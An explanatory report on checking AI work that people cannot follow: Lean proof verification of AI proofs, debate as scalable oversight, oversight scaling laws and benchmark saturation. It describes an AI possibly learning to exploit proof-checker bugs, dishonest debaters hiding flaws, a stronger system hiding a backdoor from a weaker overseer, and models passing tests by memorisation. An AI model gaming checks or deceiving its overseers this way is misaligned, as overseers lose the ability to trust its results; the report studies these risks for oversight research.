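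The software for this is called a proof assistant, and Lean is the one mathematicians use most. Here is roughly how it would handle the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. The user states the theorem in Lean's language: if a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k.
2. A person or an AI system supplies the idea, which here is to take k = m + n.
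3. A large program called the elaborator expands the idea into a chain of tiny steps and fills in what the author left out.
4. A much smaller program, the kernel, goes through the chain and checks that each step follows from Lean's rules and earlier results. Here it has to confirm that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
5. If every step passes, later proofs can use the theorem.

Even if the AI system makes things up or the elaborator has bugs, the kernel will reject any step that doesn't follow, so a proof assistant can check work by an author nobody trusts. But the kernel has to be correct, and it hasn't always been. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026), the manual from the nonprofit that develops Lean, describes a bug that Ramana Kumar found in July 2026. A malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. The developers fixed the bug that month.

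Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. If a false proof had an independent 1% chance of getting past each of three kernels, it would get past all three one time in a million. Using several kernels therefore protects well against accidents, but less well against sabotage. A kernel called nanoda didn't have the bug Kumar found in Lean, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. An AI system trained on whatever Lean accepts might learn to look for such proofs.

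None of this helps if the formal statement doesn't match what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. It claims that, for natural numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

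People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a theorem assumes a number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such number exists.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released its proof about the equations of fluid flow, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), as a written paper and a Lean version. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to reach the proof. A second model took another 17 hours to formalise it, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026).

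According to the theorem, a fluid driven by a smooth outside force can develop a singularity, a point where its speed becomes infinite, in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which can be settled by proving any one of four statements. OpenAI's system proved statements C and D, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, and both allow an outside force. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that people who discuss the problem usually mean the versions without one. Someone who read that Lean had checked the solution could therefore rightly trust the proof but mistakenly think it covered those versions.

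OpenAI made the Lean code public, so outsiders could test it, but they were slow to start. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* found no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside the company had compiled the code in a clean environment, audited its axioms and confirmed that it stated C and D. *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (NPR, 2026) reports that mathematicians interviewed that month believed the proof was correct. By October, Hales was listing the proof among completed formalisations.

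The Lean version doesn't show that the written paper is correct, however. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds places where they prove different things. One lemma in the paper controls a function's output using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs five, and it uses a different argument. The weaker result is still enough to prove the final theorem in Lean, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma can't cite the Lean proof as evidence that the lemma is true.

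Bastounis and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose with a school-level problem. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but the proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was correct.

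They don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so we can't use it to estimate how often translations of actual papers go wrong. Their examples are better evidence of that, though there are only a few.

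### The Riemann proof

Outsiders checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis much faster. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They went through four questions that Buzzard had published the week before.

| Buzzard's question | What the checkers did |
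|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | Used the existing definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had already vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Ran several independent kernels on an exported copy that contained no runnable code |

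Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to make the proof easier.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the checks at MIT. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The nanoda kernel accepted the proof in 28 minutes. Another kernel, con-leche, checked 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in just over three minutes. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is sound. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

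The prize will take longer, because the Clay Institute's rules call for publication, at least a two-year wait and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its president says that the rules predate AI and that the institute hasn't decided what to do, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Does formal proof only move the problem?

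Marro and colleagues argue that formal verification makes it easier to judge work beyond human comprehension but doesn't solve the problem, because people still have to understand how the tools behave and check that the inputs mean what they should. They are right, but the amount people have to check varies enormously.

For the Riemann hypothesis, very little is left to check. The statement takes one line, though it depends on other definitions. In Sutherland's log, the headline theorems and everything in Mathlib that their statements rely on total 51,692 items. These make up less than 4% of the items in the full proof and belong to a library that more than 700 people have helped build.

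The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, leaves much more to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. According to Xena, the theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works. If one of the groups were defined wrongly, the catalogue would probably be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. But a working proof wouldn't reveal a mistake that happened to make the theorem easier to prove.

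Even so, formal proof usually leaves people much less to check. An expert who read 100 lines an hour would finish those 5,600 lines in 56 hours, but would need more than 90 working years for the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof.

The risk is that people build on definitions before anyone has read them. Hales mentions a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code. Its organiser talks of the next trillion lines, while Mathlib has 2.5 million. A wrong definition in a library that large could affect thousands of later theorems, each of which Lean would accept. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) like the idea of large-scale formalisation but warn that a hasty attempt would probably do lasting damage.

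Outside mathematics, the hard part is often stating precisely what to prove. A formal proof can establish that a hospital's software never mixes up two patients' records, but nobody knows how to write "this software will help the nurses" in a formal language such as Lean.

### Debate before a weaker judge

AI systems might help people check answers they can't follow by pointing out flaws in each other's answers. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge less able than either. Each system wins by convincing the judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

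Suppose one system reports that a million-step calculation ends in 7, and the other reports that it ends in 3. The first system gives its value at the halfway point. If the second agrees with that value, their disagreement comes from the later half of the calculation. Otherwise, it comes from the earlier half. They then split that half in the same way and repeat. After about 20 rounds, they disagree over a single step, which the judge can work out by hand.

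The 2018 theory had a serious gap, because it allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2024) fixed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their theorem covers any step-by-step calculation, including those where some steps need human judgement. The honest debater has to do only slightly more work than the calculation itself takes, even against an opponent with exponentially more computing power. Settling the debate takes the same number of human judgements however long the calculation is. The result also holds when the human judgements are partly random, as long as small changes in their probabilities don't change the final answer much.

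The honest debater must still be able to say where the other side went wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how it can fail to do so, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater presents an argument with, say, 1,000 steps, one of which is false. The honest debater has good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is false. If it picks one at random, the judge will find nothing wrong with that step 999 times out of 1,000. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, and it may have built the argument so that nobody could find it.

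Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras answered this with a new version of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover may then challenge any probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

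In the example above, the estimator could give every step a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. The prover can't easily object, because it can't identify which steps deserve a lower probability and which a higher one.

The drawback is that an honest prover with 1,000 correct steps would also get 37% if the estimator couldn't tell that they were all sound. The theorem therefore assumes that a true claim has at least one argument whose conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates are slightly off. A historian with ten separate reasons to date a manuscript to 1450 has an argument like that. A long mathematical proof usually lacks this property because one bad step can ruin it, but Lean is good at checking long chains of exact steps.

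### How far can a judge fall behind?

The theorems assume that debaters play well and judges rule correctly on small points, which may not be true in practice. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. But the judges mostly lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. It would be harder to make up for a lack of ability.

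In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate with weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the judges couldn't see the text that the debaters could. When the judges had the same information as the debaters but were less able, the results were mixed compared with letting the judges answer alone. This second case is closer to the problem of judging AI that is smarter than people.

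In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast oversight gets worse as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and gave both Elo ratings. In an ordinary game, a player rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. They fitted curves to the results of four games between existing models, then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, in which people trust one model to check a slightly stronger one, which checks the next.

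When the overseer was 400 points weaker than the system it was checking, oversight succeeded an estimated 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about spotting liars), 10.0% in finding a backdoor that the stronger system had hidden in code, and 9.4% in a war game. All four rates fell further as the gap widened. Adding intermediate overseers makes each gap smaller, but every check in the chain has to succeed. If each of five checks works 90% of the time, the whole chain works 59% of the time.

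Debate did much better than the other games, but a method that fails almost half the time isn't safe for anything important. The figures come from curves fitted to a few artificial games played by models that are now old, so I wouldn't rely on their exact values. If they held for most real tasks, that would be much more worrying, because a 400-point gap isn't huge.

In a later test, Marro and colleagues had eight models attack one another's answers to mathematical questions. The final rankings stayed about the same when weaker models replaced the human judges. This doesn't show that weaker models can tell whether a particular answer is right, because rankings can stay the same despite many wrong verdicts if the mistakes are spread evenly across the models being ranked.

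### Answers that only the world can check

People can use experiments to check an answer that nobody understands. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s because it kept patients asleep through operations, and scientists still argue about exactly how general anaesthetics work. If an AI system proposed a new alloy for reasons that no engineer could follow, an engineer could still test the alloy by making a sample and bending it.

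Checking an answer this way takes a long time. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, points out that even if AI could design a perfect drug in seconds, the clinical trials would still take years. Policies can take even longer to test than drugs, because there are few countries to try them in and it takes a long time to observe enough rare events.

Suppose an AI adviser says that a new banking rule would cut the chance of a financial crisis from 4% a year to 2%. Testing this claim by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) would take about 1,140 years of data from countries with the rule and the same from countries without it. If 50 countries adopted the rule and 50 similar ones didn't, collecting the data would take about 23 years. By then the adviser would be long out of date and the banks would have changed too.

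AI already seems to produce ideas faster than scientists can test them. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

A backlog can grow even when testing speeds up. Imagine scientists in a laboratory who used to come up with 10 hypotheses a month and test them all. If AI now helps them come up with 20 and test 12, they test more than before but have 96 untested hypotheses after a year. That may be fine if they can tell which 12 to test. The survey relies on what scientists said about their own work, and two of the organisations behind it sell AI, though that is unlikely to make them exaggerate a backlog.

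### Too much to review

Human attention is scarce even for answers that people can check at a desk. Liang models the human effort in a job as a fixed amount per decision, which covers explaining what one wants, checking and correcting the output, and dividing up the work. At 0.2 hours per decision, a job with 100 decisions takes a person 20 hours and a job with 1,000 takes 200. A better AI system lowers the time per decision, but a job with ten times as many decisions still takes ten times as much human effort.

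Liang admits that this is mostly built into the model's assumptions and isn't a finding. Liang also mentions an exception for work that a machine can verify. For the Riemann proof, people had to vet the statement, but this took the same amount of vetting no matter how many million lines followed.

Mathematics already has too few reviewers, even for work that people can follow. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. A referee who spent a week on each would need about 15 years. Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

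Lean shortens the queue less than one might hope. Buzzard reports on Xena that of the 290 results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, so a reader has to open the code to find out what it proves. For many of the papers, nobody had yet worked through Buzzard's four questions. Compiling the code can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores.

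Software projects have had the same problem with lower-quality submissions. Volunteers maintain curl, a program that a vast number of devices use to transfer data, and they used to pay for reports of security flaws. Their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. By his count, fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 described a real flaw. Better models should raise that share, but someone will still have to read each report to find out whether the flaw is real.

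More accurate AI can make reviewing less productive. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 answers, of which 10 are wrong. The reviewer catches 80% of the errors but mistakenly flags 5% of the correct answers. The reviewer therefore finds 8 errors, misses 2 and raises about 50 false alarms. The next table shows what happens to the same reviewer as the AI system's error rate changes.

| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms | Flags per error found |
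|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | about 50 | about 7 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | about 50 | about 63 |

If each flag takes an hour to investigate, finding one error takes about 7 hours in the middle row and 63 in the last. An employer might reasonably stop checking at 63 hours per error if the answers were restaurant recommendations, but not if they were designs for a dam.

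A second reviewer who was as accurate as the first, made independent mistakes and checked only the flagged answers would cut the 50 false alarms to two or three. But this reviewer would also wrongly approve one or two of the 8 real errors among those answers, and would never see the 2 that the first reviewer missed.

The employer also has to know whether the reviewer catches 80% of errors or 30%. The usual way to find out is to plant known mistakes and count how many the reviewer spots. People have to write those mistakes or at least recognise them, so the test measures how well the reviewer catches errors that people can understand. An AI system's own errors may be harder to see, especially if its training has rewarded it for answers that look right.

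## How can ability above the human range be measured?

Tests of AI ability depend on human knowledge, because people usually write the questions and supply the answers. Once a model can answer every question people know how to write, its score stops rising even if its ability keeps improving.

### How a fixed test produces a false plateau

Test designers often measure ability in logits. A gain of one logit multiplies the odds of a right answer (the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong) by about 2.72. Suppose a model's ability rises by exactly one logit a year and it is given the same question each year, starting when its ability is one logit below the level that would give it an even chance.

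| Year | Odds of a right answer | Chance of a right answer | Gain over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 to 1 | 27% | – |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 23 points |
| 2 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 3 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 15 points |
| 4 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 7 points |
| 5 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 3 points |

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The model's score seems to level off around year 4, but the model improves as much in year 5 as in year 1.

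AI models quickly saturated Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. Epoch AI later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Bogaart and colleagues give 88% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and solved the last problem no AI had solved before, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

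| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Same score in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Best model of July 2025 | about 5% | −2.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | −0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3.7 |

GPT-5.4 Pro beat GPT-5 Pro by 25 points, while GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5 by 10. But the 10-point gain is larger when measured in logits (1.7 versus 1.4).

I wouldn't rely on that comparison, because it treats all the problems as equally hard and the top score depends on very few of them. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so 97.6% means 40 right answers. With one fewer, GPT-6 Astra would have scored 3.0 logits, and with one more, its score would have been infinite. In the middle of the scale, one extra right answer is worth about 0.1 logits. Converting to logits corrects the shape of the curve but can't supply information missing from the test results.

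The ECI and pretraining loss have no fixed upper limit, but the ECI combines tests like this one, so it still needs questions that the best models sometimes get wrong. Models soon learn to answer such questions. Marro and colleagues note that models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a 2021 set of school arithmetic problems, while Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME contest almost as soon as the problems came out.

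METR's time horizon has a similar limit. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and the horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50% success. If the model fails few of even the longest tasks, that point could be almost anywhere beyond them. METR estimated that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and warned that this was at the upper end of what its tasks could measure.

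Longer tasks would help, but METR needs to know how long each one takes people. Timing three people on each of 20 month-long (160-hour) tasks would take 9,600 hours of skilled work, or about five working years. The hours needed double whenever the time horizon doubles.

### Wrong answer keys and other faults

Mistakes in the answer key lower the highest score that a model can get. If a share *e* of the questions have a wrong key, and a model that solves one of them never gets credit, then

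measured score = (1 − e) × true score

With 10% of the keys wrong, the model in the first table would score 24%, 45%, 66%, 79%, 86% and 88%. Converting the last two scores to logits would give a rise in ability of about 0.24 that year, when the actual rise was 1.

FrontierMath had many more mistakes than that. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, including two public ones. If nobody could have earned credit on those 19 problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version of Tier 4, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been about three fifths of the available points.

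That is the worst case, since models may have got credit for some of the faulty problems. But Bogaart and colleagues report that all the models' scores rose after the revision, so part of the jump from 38% to 88% came from the corrections. The rankings stayed similar, so the old test was better at showing which model was ahead than how much room was left for improvement.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software repairs, had faults that could raise or lower scores. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found that at least 59% of them, or about 82 tasks, had software tests that rejected working solutions. A flawless programmer might therefore have scored only about 84% on the full benchmark.

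OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks during training. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a faulty test by copying details missing from the task description, such as the name of a function. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming.

FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but OpenAI paid for the collection and, before the revision, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. This access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back.

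The software that connects a model to a test can also lower the model's score. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports results on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive test of reasoning. OpenAI gives the higher score as 99.9%. Anyone who saw only the 62.7% would have thought the test could still measure large improvements.

### Letting models set the questions

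Marro and colleagues use the term "post-comprehension regime" for a situation in which present methods of testing can't detect any significant improvement in the best models. They give four conditions, at least one of which holds in that regime:

- People can't reliably write questions that challenge the best models.
- People can't practically verify a reference answer, even if a model proposes one.
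- People can't evaluate a whole answer.
- People can't tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one, so labels of difficulty stop meaning much.

The errors in FrontierMath suggest that writing correct reference answers was already difficult, though people could still find and fix the mistakes. Marro and colleagues propose critique-resilient benchmarking for when people can no longer do this. In this method, the models write the questions and look for faults in each other's answers.

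1. One model writes a question and answers it.
2. All the other models look for faults in the question and in that answer. If the judges uphold even one criticism, the researchers drop the question.
3. Another model tries the question. If it gives up, the author of the question wins.
4. Otherwise the author either accepts the answer, in which case the answering model wins, or points to a specific error or gap.
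5. The two models can debate the criticism before a panel of other models votes on it. A unanimous vote settles the matter. If the panel splits, people decide, but they only have to judge the disputed point.

The researchers then turn wins and losses into ratings with the formula

Pr(success) = σ(β − θ)

where β is the answering model's ability, θ is the question's difficulty and σ is the same function that the ECI uses. If β is 2 and θ is 0.5, the model has a σ(1.5) = 82% chance of success. Nobody has to say in advance how hard a question is, because the procedure estimates θ from which models fail it. The estimate of θ combines the author's general skill at setting hard questions with an adjustment for the particular question.

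The team tried this on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer it. Of the 2,464 pairings, 1,897 counted towards the ratings, and the answering model won about 65% of those. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale formed the top group, and GPT-3.5 came last. The ranking agreed well with results on three mathematics contests written by people (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). Ratings from part of the data correctly predicted 92% of the remaining outcomes, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common result.

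An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong, because all the critics may have missed the error. To estimate how often this happened, the team looked for pairs of surviving answers to the same question that contradicted each other, since at least one answer in such a pair must be wrong. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, found contradictions in 4.2% of 3,779 pairs. Among the four strongest models, the figure was at most 0.4%.

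Models that don't contradict each other may all be wrong, because they can make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Researchers can still run stronger critics on the old answers later, without writing new questions.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how well people would judge much stronger models. The panel agreed on nearly all the criticisms of answers and sent only 44 to people. Because people judged so few, replacing them with weaker models, as the team did, could hardly have changed the rankings.

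Measuring progress over many years is also difficult. The formula depends only on the difference between β and θ, so the researchers set the average β of the group to zero. If every model became one logit better at answering and set questions one logit harder, no rating would change. Keeping old models in the group gives a fixed point of comparison, but a model that is five logits short of a question answers it correctly less than 1% of the time, so its results soon provide very little information. Researchers would have to link generations through models of intermediate ability, and each link would add some error.

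### What other methods need from people

Other methods ask different things of the people who run them.

| Method | What people have to provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head contest | Rules that determine the winner | Skill at the game may not carry over to useful work |
| Consistency check | A logical relation between answers | Consistent answers can all be wrong |
| Unsolved problem | A precise statement and a way to check a solution | Most models may score zero |
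| Generated puzzle | A method of building puzzles and rating their difficulty | The ratings may be wrong |
| Grading by hand | Experts who can recognise better work | Experts may miss differences between very good answers |

Contests can measure ability above the human range because people can see who won even when no one understands the moves, as when one chess program checkmates another. Contests have no top score, since opponents can keep improving too. But the ratings only rank players relative to each other, as in Marro and colleagues' method, and a simple game can't distinguish between players once they all play it perfectly.

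Consistency checks can test a model even when people don't know the right answers, as long as they know how the answers to different questions should be related. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed testing superhuman models this way in 2023, and found contradictions in a chess program's evaluations, GPT-4's forecasts and AI judgements in legal cases.

For example, if a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 50% chance that it won't, at least one figure is wrong. A gambler who trusted both figures would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bill passes and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it fails, and would lose 10 cents whether or not the bill passed. In a later study, Paleka and colleagues used this kind of guaranteed loss to measure inconsistency in forecasts and found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. But passing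 a consistency check is only weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that answers 50% to every question would pass the check on the bill.

**Unsolved problems** that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve are hard by human standards, and nobody can leak the answers before someone finds them. But news of individual successes is a poor measure of ability, because companies choose what to attempt and what to announce. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that finding the ten solutions took only about $2,000 worth of tokens, and quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. Ten solutions out of twelve attempts would be much more impressive than ten out of a thousand.

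In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom give every model the same 68 problems, a budget of $300 per problem and the same requirement to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. All 68 are questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Bloom chose the problems from 652 candidates for their interest and difficulty, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges that this selection is highly subjective. Without it, the benchmark would have included many problems that are open only because few people have tried them.

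A test this hard can hide progress when scores are near zero. If every problem is six logits above a model's ability, the model will solve about 0.2 of the 68 on average. At four logits it will solve about 1, and at two about 8. If a model started six logits below the problems and improved by two logits each year, its score would barely rise in the first year and then jump in the second.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents, so a low score at $300 per problem doesn't show what a company could solve if it spent more. Some of the 68 problems may also have no proof or disproof that any system could find, in which case the highest possible score is below 100% by an unknown amount.

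People can write questions they couldn't solve themselves by starting from the answer. In *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), a model invents a rule, such as taking the first letter of each chemical element's symbol, and writes out the sequence it produces: H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N and so on. The model being tested sees the beginning of the sequence and has to give the next five terms. Anyone who knows the rule can mark the answer.

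The sequence has to be long enough to exclude other simple rules. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter could be c, if each letter appears one more time than the last, or d, if every letter after a appears twice. The procedure therefore searches for rival rules and shows more terms until no other rule of similar simplicity fits.

It rates difficulty by how much searching it would take to find the rule. A small reference model receives the beginning of the sequence and a hint, and the procedure looks for the least costly hint that lets the model continue correctly. The difficulty in bits is

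−log₂ P + log₂ T

where P is the probability that the reference model gives to the wording of the hint, and T is the number of tokens it processes while working out the continuation. If the hint has a probability of one in a million (about 20 bits) and the model needs 1,024 tokens (10 bits), the puzzle rates about 30 bits. Each further bit doubles the estimated search. This scale comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a pattern by the length of the shortest program that generates it.

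Of 151 candidate puzzles, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, as the reference. Twelve models then tried these puzzles and did worse on those with higher difficulty ratings (a rank correlation of −0.79). The models' abilities agreed well with the ECI. According to the fitted curve, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gets two in three puzzles right at 129 bits and one in three at 190. The hardest puzzle was rated at 380 bits, so a much weaker model had helped to certify questions well beyond GPT-5.6 Sol's range.

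The ratings are only upper bounds, however, because the search may have missed a simpler hint. A puzzle rated at 300 bits could be easy for a model that spots one. The ratings also depend heavily on the reference model. GPT-5.6 Sol's one-in-three point was 190 bits with Qwen3-14B but 283 with the smaller Qwen3-8B, even though the hardest puzzle under Qwen3-8B was rated at only 190. Hernández-Orallo also says that there are few puzzles in the range above the best models. The test covers only sequences, mostly drawn from Western culture and written in English. The test is a promising way to keep making harder questions, but a model could get much better at it without getting better at medicine or law.

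Experts can grade work by hand when it has no answer key, as Epoch AI did with tasks from its own staff. This method comes closest to measuring what employers want to know, but it takes a lot of the experts' time and depends on whether they can tell good work from better work.

### What a judge can't tell apart

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) describes each person or model by which inputs it can tell apart, and proves what follows from limits on that ability. If two inputs look the same to a judge, the judge must treat them the same way.

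Suppose a judge marks solutions to arithmetic problems only by their final digit. One model reads the final digit and follows the reasoning, while another reads only the digit. The two can give identical replies on everything the judge tests, so the judge cannot tell that the first model notices more. But a model that misreads every 8 as a 3 will give the same reply to solutions ending in either digit, and the judge will catch this if the test includes both.

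In general, a model that makes every distinction the judge makes can pass any test the judge can grade, as long as each question has an acceptable answer. With enough testing, a pass therefore shows that the model is at least as discerning as the judge, but not how much more discerning. Adding more questions doesn't change this, but adding a second judge who reads the reasoning does, because the two judges together can tell apart solutions that the first can't.

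The proof makes assumptions that no real test meets. A pass guarantees what the theorem says only if the judge tries every possible input. The theorem also assumes that a model always gives the same reply to the same input. This matters less, because repeated trials are likely to expose a model that answers at random. In a test where the model has to send back something the judge can't distinguish from the input, a model that can't tell two inputs apart has at most a one in four chance of replying acceptably to both. If the judge tries each input five times, that limit falls to about one in a thousand.

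A more serious limitation is that a system can tell inputs apart without being able to do anything with them. A program that copies its input distinguishes every input perfectly without understanding any of them. Language models can copy their prompts too, so even a weak one may be as discerning as possible by this definition. As Mahran acknowledges, a model that can prove a theorem usually differs from one that can't in something other than how well it distinguishes inputs.

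The result is more useful as a warning about judges. If an expert can't tell an excellent business plan from an even better one, they will give both the same mark. Models' scores will then level off at the limit of the expert's judgement, as if the models had stopped improving.

Still, the judge in the theorem doesn't have to be an unaided person. A spectator who can't tell which of two chess moves is better can see who wins the game, and a mathematician who would have missed an error can confirm it when a critic points it out. People can measure ability far beyond their own if it leads to results that they or their instruments can tell apart.

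## Does progress slow when human understanding falls behind?

A developer can keep raising a model's score without knowing how the model achieves it. But science and engineering need someone to choose the next problem, find the faults in earlier work and apply the results, and people have done most of this work so far. If they no longer understand the results, they may do it badly or not at all.

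### Why progress might need understanding

The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. For example, a hospital manager might ask an AI system how to shorten the waiting list, when a doctor would have asked which patients get worse while they wait. A perfect answer to the manager's question might not help the patients much.

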